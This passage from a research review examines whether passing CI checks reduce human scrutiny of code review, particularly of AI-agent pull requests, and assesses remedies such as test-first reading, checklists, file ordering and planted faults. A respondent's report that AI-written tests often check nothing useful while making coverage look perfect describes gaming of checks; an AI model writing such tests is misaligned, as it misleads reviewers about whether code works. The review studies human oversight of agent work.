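| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79% | 62% |
| Restructured code that should behave as before | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Code in which several things run at once | 12% | 11% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |
| Complex new features | 12% | 8% |

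In every category, respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones. The difference was largest for restructured code, where the author claims that nothing has changed for the user and tests may not cover every case. Few respondents would accept a security change on the basis of passing tests, whoever wrote it. That is consistent with the earlier model, in which a longer review is justified when a missed defect would do more harm.

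The differences between the columns probably exaggerate the effect of AI authorship, because the questions about AI-written changes always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation. The researchers therefore describe the differences as upper bounds. Answers about imagined pull requests also don't show how people review real ones, for example when they are tired.

About six in ten respondents would probably accept AI-written tests without further explanation if CI passed, although CI can't show that a new test checks the right thing. One respondent had learned this and now gives AI-written tests "maximum scrutiny", because they often check nothing useful while making coverage look perfect.

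In open answers, 125 respondents (62.5% of the 200 who gave a substantive answer, and about half of the whole sample) described checking AI-written changes more actively, for example by running the code locally or reading the tests. In response to another question, about a quarter of the people who gave a usable answer said their comments on AI-written changes had become blunter and less like mentoring, which offers a different explanation for the smaller number of direct comments on agents' work.

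When Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers about their conditions for starting to review an AI-written change, two-thirds chose passing CI or tests, the most common choice. Half said they would put off reviewing a change that altered behaviour but had no tests. A reviewer who distrusts agents may therefore ask for more tests, which an agent can supply in minutes. If the reviewer then accepts those tests without reading them, their distrust has made them rely more on the agent's test results.

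Some respondents asked for stronger evidence, such as a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. This requirement would have caught the 17 performance fixes whose tests passed on both versions.

### Faults that pass the checks in a laboratory

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice faults in an agent's code when the checks pass. In the study, 36 people, mostly with intermediate Python skills, completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that the checks missed, and in two it had a fault that made the checks fail. Each failed check came with a comment describing the problem.

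Participants had to pass hidden tests before they could submit each task. The researchers had told them the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults that the checks missed (39%). In one task, the agent's code for a member's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the instructions would not have exposed the fault, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero.

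People relied on the passing check alone in only six of the 71 cases. In another 23, their extra checks were general, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases, they examined a risk specific to the task. They produced evidence that showed the fault in 35 of these, recognised the fault in 30, and fixed it in 26. In the remaining two of the 71 cases, they fixed the fault in other ways.

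Most people didn't simply accept the passing result, but many of their checks couldn't have found the fault. On the tasks where they failed to fix it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. This supports the earlier suspicion that reviewers are poor judges of how well they have checked.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. More time may have helped them find the fault, but repairing it also takes time, so the difference overstates the benefit of looking longer.

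Participants fixed 51% of these faults in the second half, up from 28% in the first. By then they had seen their earlier results, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. They made extra checks no more often than before, but more of those checks were relevant to the task.

A failed check also seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults right after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from only six participants, so the researchers treat it as suggestive. If the pattern holds up, reviewers would lose these reminders to look closely when agents always edit until their tests pass.

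The experiment probably differs from real code review. Participants wore eye-tracking smart glasses and knew they were being studied, which may have made them more careful. But one admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low stakes, and participants spent less time than many real reviews take. They also directed the agent themselves, so the results apply best to developers reviewing changes they requested. A colleague who receives the finished pull request might read it with fresher eyes or know less about what it should do.

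### Crowding out or closer checking

Several findings are consistent with reviewers accepting test results instead of judging for themselves whether an agent's code is right. People often merge agents' changes with no visible correction, and they write fewer direct comments on them than on human changes. In the earlier study of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code, comments fell and approvals rose over time. The laboratory participants missed most of the faults that the checks had missed, but were confident that they hadn't.

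The evidence that reviewers distrust agents and check their work more closely comes from reviewers' own reports and from acceptance rates. The reviewers in the survey said they held AI-written changes to a higher standard even when CI had passed, and many described new checking habits. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, more than half of the developers also reported extra effort on verification. People reject agents' changes more often too, but worse code would explain that equally well.

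It is easier to show that reviewers distrust agents' pull requests than to show how that distrust affects what they find. No study here compared the number of defects that distrustful reviewers found in agents' pull requests with the number that reviewers found in human ones.

The two views may also describe different people. A maintainer who receives an agent's pull request from a stranger has good reason to be suspicious. A developer who has asked for a change, watched the agent work and seen its tests pass may be much more willing to merge it. Dautovi and Wu's data fit this loosely. People merged 56% of the agent pull requests that had a comparable human pull request in the same repository, and 79% of those that did not. The second group includes projects where a single developer runs the agent. But Codex wrote 78.5% of the second group and only 29.5% of the first, so the gap in merge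 rates may reflect the agent or the way people use it.

If this is right, the risk of crowding out is greatest for changes that only the agent's user sees. These changes get few comments, so studies of review discussion would mostly miss them.

### What none of these studies isolates

None of the studies in this section separates the effect of the attached test results from the effect of the rest of an agent's change. The AIDev studies compare agents with people, and their main results don't compare similar agent pull requests with and without a test report. Survey respondents were asked to assume that CI had passed in every scenario, so their answers show how much authorship matters when CI passes but can't show how much the pass itself matters.

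The laboratory study comes closest to measuring the effect of a passing check, because it controlled both the code and the check result. But every task had checks, so no group reviewed the same faulty code without a passing check. People did better when a check failed, but the code was different and the failure came with a comment describing the fault. The passing checks may have lowered the 39%, or these faults may be hard to find in any case.

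Existing pull requests could provide some evidence of how an agent's test report affects reviewers. Among changes that passed CI, researchers could compare those whose descriptions report a test run with similar ones from the same agent and repository that don't. However, agents may report tests more often on larger or riskier changes, and careful developers may be more likely to ask for the report. An experiment could avoid both problems by removing the testing section from a random half of the descriptions and leaving the code, tests and CI result unchanged. Measuring the effect of the CI result too would require another group with the green tick also removed, since the two results may influence reviewers differently.

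## Ways to keep reviewers checking, and whether they work

No study described so far shows how much a passing check lowers scrutiny, so a team worried about this has to choose a remedy without knowing what is wrong. Most remedies are meant for reviewers who trust the checks too much. If reviewers are instead right to spend less effort, or authors are fixing faults before review, these remedies take time and uncover few faults.

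Researchers have tested five remedies in experiments, but none of the experiments varied whether reviewers saw a passing check. The results therefore show whether a remedy helps people find faults, but not whether it cancels the effect of a passing check.

### Reading the tests before the code

In *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Spadini, Palomba and colleagues tested whether reviewers do better if they read the changed tests before the changed production code. Their 92 participants, most of whom programmed daily, reviewed one or two changes to JPacman, a small open-source project. Each change contained four or five bugs and two or three maintainability issues, such as a badly named variable. One group saw the tests first and another saw the production code first, but both could switch between the two. A third group saw only the production code.

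| Average per review | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability issues found in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs found in test code | 40% | 17% | Tests not shown |
| Maintainability issues found in test code | 18% | 13% | Tests not shown |
| Time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

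Reviewers who started with the tests found more than twice the share of test bugs, but far fewer maintainability issues in the production code. Both differences were statistically significant, but the extra 44 seconds they spent was not. Sun and colleagues summarise the experiment as finding no significant effect on the overall quality and quantity of comments, which omits this trade-off.

People who read the tests, whether before or after the production code, were no better at finding bugs in that code than people who never saw the tests. This suggests that a gap in the tests may not lead reviewers to the fault behind it, although these reviews lasted only about seven minutes.

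At the online shop, the benefit of reading tests first would depend on which tests the refund author wrote. If the author pasted $50 as the expected answer for a $30 return, the mistake is visible in the test file, where test-first reviewers did better. If both tests refund the whole order, the reviewer has to notice that no test covers a partial refund and then check the line with the subtraction. A test that refunds $40 from an $80 order looks correct, so reading it first might reassure the reviewer.

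Test-first review relies on reviewers having spare attention that they aren't already giving to the tests. If they have already shifted their effort to the tests, the rule gains nothing, and they may overlook tangled code that tests wouldn't detect.

Reviewing tests first would also require many developers to change their habits. In a separate survey of 103 developers, 18% always or almost always started with the tests, and 40% never or almost never did. Some said they couldn't judge the tests until they understood the code, and others said the tests were too poorly written to learn from. Six said they start with the tests only when they don't know the code well. According to *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), reviewers chose to go through all the tests before any production code in 1,188 GitHub pull requests. That was 29% of the pull requests that contained both kinds of file and whose reviewers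 didn't follow alphabetical order.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

A single instruction had the largest effect of any remedy tested on code. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The code had two security flaws. It wrote unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

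One group received no special instruction. The others learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and some of them also had to work through a checklist of either 22 general items or seven items chosen for this change.

| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
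| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The paper reports 61% for the last cell, but its count of 28 out of 41 gives 68%. The researchers also say that the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. Reviewers found 12% of the flaws without the instruction and 54% with it, about four and a half times as many.

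The researchers asked every participant to assume that the code compiled and all the tests passed, so the instruction worked on people who believed the checks were green. We can't tell from this study whether that belief caused the 3% and 21%, because nobody reviewed the code without it. Some uninstructed reviewers said they had focused on other things, such as code structure. One assumed that "there would be some separate security assessment", which is much like assuming that the tests would have caught a problem.

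It is unclear whether the instruction slows reviewers down or makes them miss other problems. The researchers used review time as a statistical control and did not compare it between groups. They had also removed other problems from the code, so the experiment couldn't show whether people who look for security flaws overlook faulty logic. The instruction also can't give reviewers knowledge they lack. Of the reviewers who missed the outdated algorithm despite the instruction, seven said they didn't know enough to recognise it.

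An instruction to look for security problems wouldn't lead a reviewer to the faulty subtraction, though it might make them ask whether the function should record who requested the refund. "Check that every customer gets the right amount" would lead them to it, because they would have to try a figure, such as a $30 return, and would see $50 come out. Whoever writes the instruction has to guess what kind of fault to look for, and the best guide is what the tests leave out.

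This remedy assumes that reviewers read carefully but look for the wrong faults. If they stop reading once they see the tick, they will probably also skip an extra sentence on every pull request.

### Checklists and guided reviews

A checklist adds specific questions to a general instruction. In the security experiment, neither checklist significantly improved on the instruction alone. Of the 76 people who received a checklist, 32 found it helpful, and a few said they read it only after finishing the review.

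Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested checklists on ordinary defects. Seventy developers each reviewed one small change and two large ones. Some had no guidance, some had a checklist, and some had a guided checklist, in which the review tool led them step by step through questions fitted to the change. Reviewers with the guided checklist found more defects in the small change. Those with the plain checklist found more in one of the large changes, and more for the time they spent. Overall, the researchers found no strong relationship between guidance and performance.

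About 72% of the participants didn't regularly review code, and they found few defects whatever guidance they had, so the results may not apply to experienced reviewers. The researchers expected checklists to help by reducing mental load, but participants who reported a higher load performed better. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, concludes that checklists help with complex reviews but may lower performance on simple ones. The guided checklist did help on the small change, which suggests that the form of the list matters too.

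For the refund function, whether a checklist helps would depend on its wording. A reviewer can truthfully answer yes to "Does the change include tests?" and move on. To answer "Does a test run each branch?", they would need to look at the second branch, which no test runs, and would see the subtraction there.

Checklists are meant for reviewers who skip steps they would take if asked. If discussion has fallen because authors now fix faults before review, a checklist will make reviewers confirm items the authors have already dealt with. Listing items that CI already checks wastes reviewers' time under any of the four explanations.

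### Changing the order of the files

Reviewers tend to start at the top of the review tool's alphabetical file list. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 participants to review a change to five Java files with two planted bugs, one in the first file and one in the last. For about half, the researchers swapped the positions of those two files.

One bug was a condition that left out a group of customers who should have received a discount, much like the refund fault. When its file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The researchers report this as 64% lower odds for the last position, which is a 41% drop in the share of reviewers who found the bug. The other bug was a missing "break" statement that made the program run on into the wrong case. Reviewers also found it more often when its file came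 first (52%, compared with 43% when it came last), but this smaller difference could easily be chance.

Reordering the files didn't change the total review time. On average, the first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Moving a risky file to the top therefore takes attention away from whichever file moves to the bottom.

Roughly three-quarters of the participants thought that a bug's position hadn't affected whether they found it. Developers worry more when asked about file order in general. In *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), Rahman, Codabux and Roy surveyed 1,355 developers. Of these, 64% were concerned that alphabetical order may cause them to miss bugs, and only 10% considered it the best order.

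*Does Order Matter?* (2026), by the same three researchers, covers 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. It reports that later bug fixes touched 56.7% of the files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The gap is small, and the measure counts more than half of all files as buggy, which suggests that it picks up many fixes unrelated to the original review. Alphabetical position also depends on a file's folder, and some folders may hold riskier code. Files with review comments were no less likely to need a later fix, which is another reason not to treat comments as a measure of scrutiny.

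A better file order helps the shop's reviewer only by bringing them to the refund function while they are fresh, and gives them no reason to question the subtraction. Placing the test file first would help more, since 35% of the surveyed developers who don't read tests first said they follow the tool's order.

File order matters if reviewers' attention runs out partway through a change, which could happen under any of the four explanations. Reordering files unnecessarily does little harm, as long as nothing important moves to the end.

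### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

The evidence for this remedy comes from outside software. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, recruited 199 people online, showed them pictures of meals, and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Some worked alone, while others had suggestions from a simulated AI system, which were sometimes wrong.

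Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three other designs tried to make people think first. In one, participants chose an answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it. Participants using these three designs relied less on wrong suggestions than those who saw the suggestion at once, but they still accepted some wrong answers that they would have avoided alone.

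Waiting half a minute and deciding twice both take time, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Participants who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more. A team that introduced such rules might therefore face complaints, and the rules might help least the reviewers who most need them.

Choosing an ingredient also takes far less work than reviewing code, and people could compare the AI system's suggestion with their own answer. A tick doesn't give the reviewer a refund amount to compare. Any benefit would have to come from the reviewer's first decision, so it matters what the team asks for. A reviewer who only has to choose between "approve" and "reject" can still skim the code, but one who must write down what the function pays for one ordinary return will probably work through the $30 example and find the fault.

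### Proposals for showing check results differently

The other remedies are proposals, and the experiments above test at most part of the reasoning behind them. For example, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* proposes human-controlled quality gates at key points in an AI-assisted review, and lists automation bias among the problems still to solve.

The closest equivalent to deciding first is to hide the check result until the reviewer has finished a first reading. This assumes that reviewers trust passing checks too much. If they are right to spend less effort on changes that pass, hiding the result is expensive. With the earlier model's numbers, a reviewer who doesn't know the result spends 46 minutes on each of 100 changes. One who knows it spends 30 minutes on each of the 88 that passed and sends the 12 failures back unread. Hiding the result therefore adds about 33 hours of review,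 which cost $3,920, and stops about one more defective change, which saves about $2,000.

A team that hides test results could avoid having reviewers read failing changes by sending them only changes that pass. But reviewers would soon learn that everything they receive has passed, so hiding the result would conceal nothing. For the refund function, hiding the result removes a reason to stop checking early but doesn't direct reviewers to the subtraction.

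Another proposal is to require reviewers to check the test files before a change can merge. The test-first experiment suggests that this requirement alone would achieve little, because the group that saw the production code first also had to review the tests, yet found only 17% of the bugs in them. A tool can confirm that a reviewer opened a test file, but not that they considered which cases the tests miss. Like test-first review, the rule is based on the assumption that reviewers neglect tests. Where they don't, it adds an unnecessary step to every change.

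Teams could also show, beside the tick, which code the tests did not cover. This assumes that reviewers try to match their effort to the strength of the tests but don't know how strong the tests are. If that assumption is wrong, little effort would be wasted, although complacent reviewers could ignore the warning as easily as they ignore the test file. Of all the remedies, this one would help the refund reviewer most directly, because a coverage report would mark the subtraction as untested.

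Once the author added the test that refunds $40 from an $80 order, a coverage report would no longer help, but mutation testing might. If the tool replaced "total minus amount" with "amount", the function would still pay $40 and the test would still pass, so the tool would still mark the line as poorly tested. But if the tool only changed the minus to a plus, the function would pay $120, the test would fail, and the line would look well tested.

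Using an AI reviewer to catch what automated checks miss may not solve the problem either. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models code to audit along with notes from a static analysis tool, some of them false. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate step raised accuracy by 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and uncertain.

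### Planting known faults

A team could also insert faults into some of the changes under review and record how many the reviewers report. As in the trial proposed earlier, the team would have to choose faults that the tests miss, and the review tool would have to remove them before the changes merged.

Planting faults doesn't depend on a particular explanation for the fall in discussion, and it could help a team choose between explanations. If authors' own repairs explain the fall, reviewers should find as many planted faults as before. If they find fewer, they are checking less, but the team would still need to work out whether they are checking too little. To measure a change, the team would also need to plant faults before it alters its checks, so that it has a baseline.

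Planted faults would measure teams better than individuals. If one in 20 reviews contains a planted fault, a reviewer who does ten reviews a week sees about 26 faults in a year. If they find half, their true detection rate could be from about 30% to 70%. Ten such reviewers together see about 260, and if they also find half, the range narrows to about 44% to 56%.

Planting faults might improve reviewing as well as measure it. In the laboratory study of agent-written code, people seemed to find more hidden faults just after a check had failed, and learning that they had missed a planted fault could have a similar effect. But reviewers might resent the planted faults, or spend their time looking for ones that resemble those they have seen before. Reporting a planted fault also takes time that they could spend on real ones.

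The shop could plant a mistake like the refund function's in another function, such as one that calculates a discount, and see how many of its reviewers notice it when all the tests pass. This wouldn't reveal the error in the refund function itself.
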